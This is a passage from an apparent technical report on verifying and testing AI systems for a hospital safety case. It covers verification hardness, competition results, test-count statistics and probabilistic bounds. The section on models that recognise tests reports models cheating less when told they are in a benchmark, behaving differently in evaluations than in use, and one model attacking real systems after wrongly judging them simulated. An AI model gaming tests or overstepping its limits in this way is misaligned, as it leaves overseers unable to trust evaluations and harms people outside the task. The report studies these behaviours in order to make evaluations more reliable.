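Exact verification can stay hard even when a network's weights are slightly randomized, so the hard cases do not all depend on exact weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considers networks in which every weight receives a small random error, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. He proves that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier has a manageable average running time (polynomial in the size of the problem) for every starting network. The proof uses puzzles in which either all the clauses can be true or at least a tenth must be false. The difference in the network's output between these two cases grows with the number of clauses, and the random errors are almost never large enough to hide it. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show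 that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

The number of inputs and layers also matters. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the running time of known exact algorithms as roughly

N^((ℓ − 1)d)

for a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and a description N bits long. The exponent is about 4 for three layers and two inputs, and about 30 for seven layers and five inputs. The paper also proves, under another standard assumption, that no algorithm can improve much on this kind of growth in general. Practical verifiers often do far better than the formula, but it helps explain why small controllers with a few sensor readings are good candidates for exhaustive checks.

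### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) provides the broadest comparison of current tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and whoever proposes it sets the time limits, which may total at most six hours. Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks in the main track that exceeded the cap, at 15.0 and 11.5 hours. Each team chose one of three cloud computers of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with more processor cores instead.

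The main track had 3,373 instances. The table shows the four tools that decided the most, along with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Total decided | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% |
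| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% |

SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs, partly because it produced results on fewer benchmarks. ACAS Xu gives a fairer comparison because both tools attempted it. SuperSimple proved 54 of its 139 true properties, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. On a malware-detection benchmark, however, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121, so splitting added almost nothing. A developer can save compute by trying the quick bounds first and splitting only when they fail.

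The participants voted on which benchmarks to include, and some proposers removed instances that were too easy, so the 94 per cent is not an estimate of how often an exhaustive check would succeed on a new network. Some tools also returned wrong verdicts or reported a counterexample without supplying it, and NeuralSAT had 94 such results.

Building a verifier may be getting easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second. The hospital would still need someone to write the specification.

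Timeouts are common even for networks whose developers trained them to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, each with 10,000 test images. For each image, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to determine whether the classification would stay correct if every colour value changed by a small amount, between 1 and 8 steps on a scale of 255. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994, or 5 per cent, were still undecided at the time limit. Those queries used about 832 hours of computing, most of the computing time the hospital has for its entire safety case.

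The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3 per cent for one network to 14.33 per cent for a wider version of a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

| CIFAR-10 network, changes of up to 2 steps | Certified as robust | Undecided | Highest possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The standard network has the higher certified share, but the wider one may be more robust. The ranges overlap because some queries are undecided, so a developer cannot tell which network is better.

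### Which parts of an AI system are small enough

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, almost 1,300 times as many. Developers of frontier models seldom publish current figures, but some later language models have around a trillion.

Size is only a rough guide, as these results for α,β-CROWN show:

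| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
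| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

Tools had more time for VGG-16 and only 18 instances to check, some of which changed a single pixel. A small change leaves most neurons fixed as active or inactive, so even a large network may need few splits. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but use attention, which is harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, and nobody found a counterexample to any of them.

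None of these results is an exhaustive check of what the network does. For an image classifier, each instance covers small changes to one picture. Some properties of small controllers are much broader. In one competition benchmark, 12 networks with two to six inputs each certify the safety of a control system, and the property has to hold for every state in a bounded range. Three tools decided all 12.

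The hospital can therefore plan an exhaustive check of its permission rules and of the protocol between the gate and the pharmacy. Its small neural network is also a reasonable candidate. If the network resembles ACAS Xu, checking 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds each would take at most six GPU-hours, as much GPU time as 600 tests of the whole system. A check could still time out, but any parts already proved would stay proved.

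A small filter in front of a language model is another candidate for an exhaustive check. The safeNLP filters classify sentences after a larger model has turned each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. One filter concerns medical questions to chatbots. Researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around their embeddings. The property to check was that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly. Two tools decided all 1,080 instances, and the property was false in 662 of them. But these results cover only the filter. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, and a point inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

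The language model that reads the hospital's requests can't be checked exhaustively. There is no specification to check it against, current tools can't handle a model of that size, and a 100-token note from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms.

The hospital could narrow the model's task instead. If requests came only through a form with 2,000 medicines and 50 standard doses, there would be 100,000 possible requests. At 0.01 GPU-hour each, running them all would use the whole budget of 1,000 GPU-hours. The result would cover every request made through the form, if the model always gives the same output for the same request and nothing else it reads, such as the patient's record, varies. It would not cover emails or handwritten notes.

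## What a number of passed tests shows

The hospital has to rely on tests for the language model that reads its requests. If the system passes every test, the failure rate the hospital can rule out depends on how many tests there were and how closely they resembled real use.

### The zero-failure rule

If a system fails on a share p of requests, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 tests all pass about 90 per cent of the time, so that result is unsurprising, but 2,995 tests all pass less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees 2,995 passes and no failures can therefore reject a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher, with at most a 5 per cent risk of rejecting it wrongly.

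To make the same argument for any p, the tester needs enough tests that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the number of tests is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, all passed | GPU-hours at 0.01 per test |
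|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 2,996 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 30 million |

The hospital's top claim is in the second row, and it would take three times the budget of 1,000 GPU-hours. If the hospital used the whole budget on tests and all 100,000 passed, it could claim a rate below 3 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence. It could claim a rate below its actual limit of 1 in 100,000 with only 63 per cent confidence.

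A single failure raises the price. With one failure among the tests, the hospital needs about 474,000 to support the same claim, and with two it needs about 630,000. It has to choose the number of tests and the permitted failures in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the figures look good will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. (Bounds that stay valid whenever testing stops need a different calculation.)

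Good systems can also fail the zero-failure test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in a million, a tenth of the hospital's limit, has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299,572 tests. A developer who wants to be likely to pass has to build a system with a failure rate well below the limit or run more tests.

### Very low failure rates

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this arithmetic to flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common limit in aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that software meets this limit takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one computer. Running a thousand computers in parallel would still take 342 years.

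Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, but they found this still required too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion hours. But someone would have to show that the failures are independent, and the only direct evidence is how often the versions fail together, which takes as much testing to measure as before. The hospital would make the same mistake of assuming independence if it measured the error rates of its language model and its neural network separately and multiplied them, because an illegible note might cause errors in both.

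Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using a different kind of probability. The 95 per cent in the zero-failure rule describes how often the method is right. It is not the probability that a particular system is safe, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini started from near-total ignorance about the failure rate. In that case, after n passes the chance of passing the next m tests is about

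n / (n + m)

After 100,000 passed tests, the hospital would have an even chance of getting through another 100,000 requests without a harmful order, and about a 9 per cent chance of getting through another million. Someone already confident in the system would calculate better odds, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier belief, which needs its own evidence.

Testing can verify failure rates that are low but less extreme, if the operator is large enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and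 night at 25 miles per hour.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so at that pace the company passed 275 million in July. The distance alone does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question, because their figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and Waymo's main tables count deaths together with serious injuries. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

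The same data support much firmer conclusions about crashes that happen more often. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, and Waymo had about three. Even allowing for chance, three crashes in 271.3 million miles imply a rate of at most 0.03 per million miles, against 0.21 for the human drivers. An outcome 20 times as common as death gives a usable answer after a twentieth of the distance. The safety case then needs an argument that fewer serious injuries also mean fewer deaths.

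### What the rule assumes

The zero-failure rule holds only if the tester draws the cases from the operational profile. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the failure rate as a sum over all possible inputs x:

failure rate = Σ fail(x) × O(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 if the system gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability that x comes up in use. This is the same quantity as the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems.

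Because O(x) is part of the formula, the failure rate can change while the system stays the same. Suppose the hospital's agent makes a harmful error on 1 typed form in a million and 1 handwritten note in 10,000. On a ward where 5 per cent of requests are handwritten, the overall rate is 0.6 in 100,000, which is within the limit. On a ward where 20 per cent are handwritten, it is 2.1 in 100,000, twice the limit. Tests on a sample of requests from the first ward would wrongly suggest that the agent is within the limit on the second.

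Waymo's record has a limit of this kind, because the human crash rates it uses for comparison cover ordinary streets but not freeways. In November 2026 the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the pause followed repeated incidents in construction zones and intervention by California's regulators. A good record against human drivers on city streets is weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones.

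A judge also has to recognise the failures. If the judge misses half of the harmful orders at random, the hospital needs about 600,000 passes instead of 300,000. If the judge always misses one kind, such as a plausible dose of the wrong medicine, no number of tests will reveal it. False alarms also take time, because a judge who wrongly flags 1 order in 1,000 would send 100 of the 100,000 tests back for a second look.

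Automated judges make large test series practical, but the judges must be tested too. AISI uses a monitor to detect models that cheat in evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples that staff had identified by hand. Because the monitor could still miss cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI "critic" that reviews millions of miles on the road each week, along with tens of billions in simulation, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. The company keeps the critic separate so that the driving system does not evaluate itself. Even so, two systems that learned from similar data may miss the same problems.

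Crash statistics for human drivers have this problem. American regulators estimate that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this when it compares all injury crashes, but not when it compares only the serious ones. The missing reports probably make human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

The last assumption is that the system stays the same. Strictly, 100,000 passes apply only to the exact model, instructions and software that the hospital tested, and if the supplier replaces the language model, the count restarts at zero. Waymo's total has the same weakness because the company keeps releasing new software. At about 50 million miles a quarter, a single version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. An operator can argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence valid, but that argument has to rest on knowledge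 of the change, which can't come from the old tests.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can produce a correct order on one run and a wrong one on the next. Running a prompt again is easier than writing a new one, so a tester with 1,000 realistic prompts might run each one 100 times and report 100,000 tests.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show how little this can add. They treat the runs of one prompt as survey statisticians treat the members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. In estimating the average success rate, n runs of one prompt are worth only

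n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. The correlation ρ measures how strongly two results for the same prompt go together. It is 0 if all prompts are equally hard, and 1 if each prompt either always passes or always fails. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and stops there. With ρ at 0.1, 100 runs are worth 9.2 independent ones and 1,000 runs are worth 9.9.

The ceiling arises because some prompts are harder than others. A hundred runs of one prompt measure its failure rate precisely but give hardly any information about the prompts the tester did not try. The ceiling does not come from one run influencing the next, and Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence of that sort in the data they examined.

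How strongly passed tests support a safety claim depends on how failures are spread. Suppose the hospital's system fails on average on 1 request in 100,000. The table gives the chance that it passes all 100,000 tests.

| Where the failures are | 100,000 requests, one run each | 1,000 requests, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Every request fails on 1 run in 100,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 request in 1,000 fails on 1 run in 100 | 37% | 53% |
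| 1 request in 100,000 fails on every run | 37% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the first run already shows whether the tester picked the bad request, so the 99 repeated runs add nothing. Bay and Yearick prove the general inequality for correct answers, and it also holds for failures. If the prompts differ in difficulty, repeated runs are less likely to turn up at least one failure than the same number of independent runs.

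The hospital usually can't tell in advance which row applies, so it should put its budget into new requests. Repeats still help after a failure, because they show whether it is rare or happens every time. Requests that staff write from a single template are probably closer to repeats than to new cases, even if the names and numbers differ.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model, unlike a crash barrier, may behave differently in tests than in use, because its output depends on everything in its input, including signs that somebody is testing it. If those signs change its behavior, its failure rate in use could be higher than its failure rate in tests. Passed tests put an upper limit on the failure rate in tests, and running ten times as many would only measure that same rate more precisely.

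Current models are good at noticing when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. In earlier tests of two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research. But when asked, both models could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from real deployment data. AISI concluded that it could not rule out that the models would behave differently in real use.

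A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which looked inside the model for signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The audit found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need that estimate to correct a test result.

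*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 an artificial task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have underestimated its cheating rate without the line nearly fivefold.

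Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent in the middle of a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation improved its results considerably if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them considerably if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real situations was widest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

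Given these results, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one when the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during one of AISI's security evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. There is no similar reason to take good behaviour at face value when a model has recognised the test.

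The hospital can reduce the problem by testing on past requests, with their original formatting and spelling mistakes, because invented requests are easier for the model to recognise as tests. It can then run the agent for a few weeks with a pharmacist approving every order, and compare the agent's error rate with its rate in the tests. This comparison works for common mistakes, but harmful orders at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would be too few to detect a difference. A good match on common mistakes would therefore support the claim about rare failures only indirectly.

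### Needing fewer tests

A tester who knows where failures are likely can test there more often. The hospital already suspects that failures are more likely with medicines that have similar names, such as hydralazine and hydroxyzine. If 1 request in 1,000 involves such a pair, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

Stratified sampling divides the requests into groups, tests each group separately and weights the results by how common each group is. This guarantees that the rare group is tested and usually makes the estimate of the overall rate more precise, but it does not reduce the number of tests that the zero-failure rule requires. If the hospital splits 100,000 tests equally between similar-name requests and all others, and every test passes, the bound on the overall rate is about 6 in 100,000. This is twice the earlier bound, because the ordinary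 requests make up 99.9 per cent of use but get only half of the tests. When nothing is known about where failures occur, testing each group in proportion to its share of use gives the tightest worst-case bound.

Importance sampling goes further by drawing cases from a different distribution Q, chosen to produce more failures, and correcting for it afterwards. Each failure counts as O(x)/Q(x), the ratio of how often the case occurs in use to how often it occurs in the tests:

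estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ fail(x) × O(x)/Q(x)

If half of the tests involve similar names, and such names are 500 times as common in the tests as on the ward, each failure counts as 1/500. If the agent confuses 1 such pair in 100, then 10,000 tests will produce about 50 failures, and the estimated rate is 50/500/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The chance error is about 14 per cent of that estimate. The same number of tests drawn at random would most likely show no failure of this kind. The whole exercise takes 100 GPU-hours.

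The precision applies only to the failures that the hospital thought of. The other 5,000 tests, all passed, show only that the failure rate from ordinary requests is below about 60 in 100,000, which is too high a limit to support the claim. The hospital needs other evidence about those requests, and proofs about the gate may supply part of it. The estimate also assumes that similar names come up in 1 request in 1,000. If they come up in 1 in 200, the true rate is five times the estimate.

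Simulation helps with situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as Waymo's example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Waymo says replaying a recording is not enough because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the tested car, so its simulator makes the other vehicles react. To turn simulated crashes into a crash rate, an engineer still has to know how often the situation occurs on real roads.

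Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried importance sampling on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They searched for inputs that made a model produce a chosen rare token, then corrected their estimate of the token's probability to account for the search. They compared it with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and estimates the token's probability from the tail. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

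Extrapolation can also use a trend across prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that each query would draw out a harmful response. This probability can be far too small to show up in a few runs, but for a specific response a tester can compute it from the model's token probabilities. The highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows. Jones and colleagues extended that trend to predict the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

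The forecast depends on the trend continuing. A model that misbehaves only in response to one particular phrase would show no trend until somebody typed that phrase. A developer can use such a forecast to decide where to look, or as a warning that a small test has missed a risk that will appear at scale. The forecast gives weaker support to a claim that the risk is absent, because that claim depends on the part of the curve nobody has observed.

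### Estimating a failure rate from the weights

All of these methods run the model. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, developed a method that instead calculates a network's average output directly from its weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next.

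Like bound propagation, the method works through the network layer by layer, but it carries an approximate probability distribution instead of a guaranteed range. Wu and colleagues describe the distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the neurons' values, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, which measure how the values spread and vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which they are all zero.

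Because the inputs are Gaussian, the program can start from their exact cumulants. At each layer it updates them for the multiplication by the weights, which is straightforward, and then for the ReLU, which requires an approximation. In a wide network each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its value is nearly Gaussian and a few orders of cumulants describe it well. If the program tracks K orders in a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error is roughly proportional to 1/nᴷ. A larger K takes more computation.

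Sampling improves slowly by comparison, because its mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many runs. Wu and colleagues prove that, at a fixed depth and for sufficiently small errors, their best method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same error, by a factor that grows in proportion to n.

They tested this on networks with 256 neurons per layer, running each network about 17 billion times to get reference values. They compared the mean squared error of their method with that of sampling for the same number of FLOPs. With four hidden layers, the new method had lower error than sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, usually by a factor of 10 to 100 and sometimes by more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the method had higher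 error than sampling once it tracked four orders of cumulants. Sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

The results for rare events bear more directly on safety. Wu and colleagues changed the end of the network so that it returned 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. Sampling with N runs is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N, because it usually finds no case, and when it does find one, its estimate is far too high. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, the new method had an error of less than 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times below that limit, or roughly 1 in 570,000. It was more accurate than every alternative they tried down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million.

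If a method like this worked on the hospital's language model, the hospital could estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 without running 300,000 tests. But the networks had random weights, and the method does not account for the structure that training gives weights. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, and they suspect that this structure was the reason. They suggest treating trained weights as part structure and part randomness, which would probably require a record of how the training went. The method also requires a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for nurses' notes.

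The output is also an estimate without a proof. The theorems bound the average error over many random networks, and they cover smoother neurons than the ReLUs in the experiments. For a particular network, the estimate could be badly wrong without any sign of it, and it has no confidence bound like the one that 299,572 passed tests provide. The savings are also measured in FLOPs rather than running time, and in the current implementation a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time.

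Wu and colleagues conjecture that some calculation of this kind can match any sampling method, given the history of how the network got its weights. They call the conjecture bold, since it would mean estimating how often one chess program beats another without having them play. For now, the method works on networks so small that running them millions of times takes little compute anyway.

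## Guarantees that hold whenever the check is stopped

The hospital may have to stop a check because its 1,000 GPU-hours have run out or because the ward needs the system on Monday. The claim it can then make depends on the kind of guarantee. An anytime guarantee is valid whenever the check stops, and it usually tightens with more compute. An asymptotic guarantee ensures the right answer only in the limit of unlimited running time. A bounded guarantee is valid only within a stated scope, such as the first 50 steps of a process.

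The hospital's gate has 40 million combinations of medicine, dose and allergy, and a program can check a million per second. If the program checks them in sequence and someone stops it after 10 seconds with no errors found, the hospital knows that the gate is correct on the first 10 million combinations. If the program instead generates new combinations by altering earlier ones, in a way that gives every combination some chance of coming up, it will eventually try them all, but after 10 seconds nobody knows how many it has covered unless it kept a record.

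### Verifier levels and what they leave out

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety-critical AI systems need quantitative guarantees. Their verifier produces the guarantee using a specification and a mathematical model of how the system affects the world. They place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column shows what remains of the guarantee at each level if verification stops early, which they do not discuss but which largely follows from their definitions.

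| Level | What the verifier does | What remains after an early stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | Nothing |
| 1–3 | Runs tests: improvised, standardised, or filled in at random from a template | Any failures found |
| 4–5 | Searches for failures automatically, at level 5 with access to the system's internal states | Any failures found |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever | Any failures found; the share covered is unknown |
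| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much is still uncovered | The share covered so far |
| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the probability of failure | The latest bound, if the method produces bounds as it runs |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | As for level 9 |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require level 8, 9 or 10. For someone with a deadline, the important step is from level 7 to level 8, because level 8 is the first at which an unfinished check yields a number.

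The ranking alone is a poor guide to dividing limited effort because it orders verifiers by how much safety they would provide "if successfully implemented", without accounting for the resources they need or their chance of success. A level 9 verifier could run for a week and prove only that the failure rate is at most 100 per cent, a bound that is sound but gives no information. An improvised level 1 test might find a harmful order in ten minutes.

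Coverage can also mislead, because the share of possible inputs checked is different from the share of inputs in actual use that those checks cover. The 10 million combinations checked in 10 seconds are a quarter of the total. If the list starts with the ward's usual medicines, those combinations might account for 99 per cent of its orders. The gate would then mishandle at most 1 order in 100, even if it were wrong on every unchecked combination. If the list starts with the rarest medicines, the same 10 seconds of checking would show almost nothing about daily use.

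Dalrymple and colleagues note elsewhere that stronger guarantees require more resources, and they recommend an "anytime" portfolio of research so that some protection is available whenever dangerous capabilities arrive. This advice concerns research planning and does not make any particular check safe to stop. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system also allows an estimate that converges on a true bound as compute increases. An auditor should treat such an estimate with care, because it may still be on the wrong side of the true value when the check stops.

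### Tightening a bound by hand

The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose output is |x|, is simple enough that we can work out an anytime bound for it by hand. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and an output above 0.6 counts as a failure, the true probability of failure is 0.4.

A program without this information can cut the range into pieces and apply interval arithmetic to each. Some pieces turn out to be entirely safe, some entirely failing, and the rest stay undecided. The total probability of the failing pieces is a lower bound on the failure probability. Adding the probability of the undecided pieces gives an upper bound.

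| Values of \|x\| still undecided | Proved safe | Proved failing | Bounds on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

Every row is true, so the program can stop at any of them. If the safety case needs a failure probability of at most 0.5, the second row is enough. The fourth row disproves the claim that the probability is at most 0.3, and the last row proves that it is at most 0.45.

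The program can never prove that the probability is at most 0.4, even though it is. Repeated halving never puts a cut at 0.6, so a small region around that value always remains undecided, which keeps the upper bound slightly above 0.4. The bounds are valid at every stage, but they meet only in the limit.

### Probabilistic branch and bound

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, apply the same idea to networks with several inputs. Each round of their algorithm takes the undecided regions with the highest probability, since deciding those would tighten the probability bounds most. It computes CROWN bounds on the network's output in each region, adds the regions it can decide to the safe or failing total, and splits the others. They prove that the probability bounds are valid after every round. They also prove that these bounds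 converge on the true probability, provided the rules for choosing and splitting regions eventually reach every part of the input space.

They tested the method on three networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, measuring how often each network violates a safety property when its inputs are uniformly distributed. They used a desktop computer without a GPU. The exact violation rates come from another program, which other researchers had run on more powerful hardware.

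| ACAS Xu network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% |

How long to run the check depends on the limit. If a regulator allowed violations on 1 per cent of inputs, one minute would be enough to reject network 5,8, and an hour would be enough to reject 4,3 and accept 4,9. None of these decisions would require the exact violation rates. But if the limit were 1 in 100,000, like the hospital's, the gaps that remain after an hour would be 200 to 600 times too wide to prove that a network met it.

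Boetius and colleagues also compared their upper bounds with those of the sampling program ε-ProVe, which hold with 99.9 per cent confidence. On 13 of 36 problems, their branch-and-bound method produced a tighter bound in less time, and its bounds are certain to hold. Sampling did better on network 4,9, where it gave an upper bound of 0.73 per cent in 20 seconds, while branch and bound had only reached 1.55 per cent after a minute.

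The method slows down as the number of input variables grows. On problems built from US census data, it checked whether a network's income predictions treat men and women alike. It finished within 30 minutes with up to seven variables but took more than an hour with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations.

Splitting on neurons helps when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) developed such a method in *BaB-prob* and compared it with that of Boetius and colleagues. Each problem was to decide whether a network keeps its answer with at least 95 per cent probability when small random noise disturbs the input. The table shows the percentage of problems each method decided within two minutes, with the better of two versions shown for BaB-prob.

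| Benchmark | Inputs | Splitting input ranges | Splitting on neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

The newer method gives up some certainty in exchange. Splitting input ranges produces boxes, whose probabilities are often easy to calculate exactly. Splitting on neurons produces regions with slanted sides, and Wang and Tsiotras estimated their probabilities by random sampling. Their method is sound in theory, but the verdicts in the experiments are statistical, with confidence above 99.99 per cent on nearly all problems, and a safety case should describe them as statistical.

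Boetius and colleagues' implementation also has a gap, because it does not account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Their method needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. The hospital could fit one to the few numbers that its small network takes as input, but would then have to defend the fit. It has no such formula for the nurses' notes given to the language model, so there it needs a way to stop sampling early.

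### Testing until the result looks good

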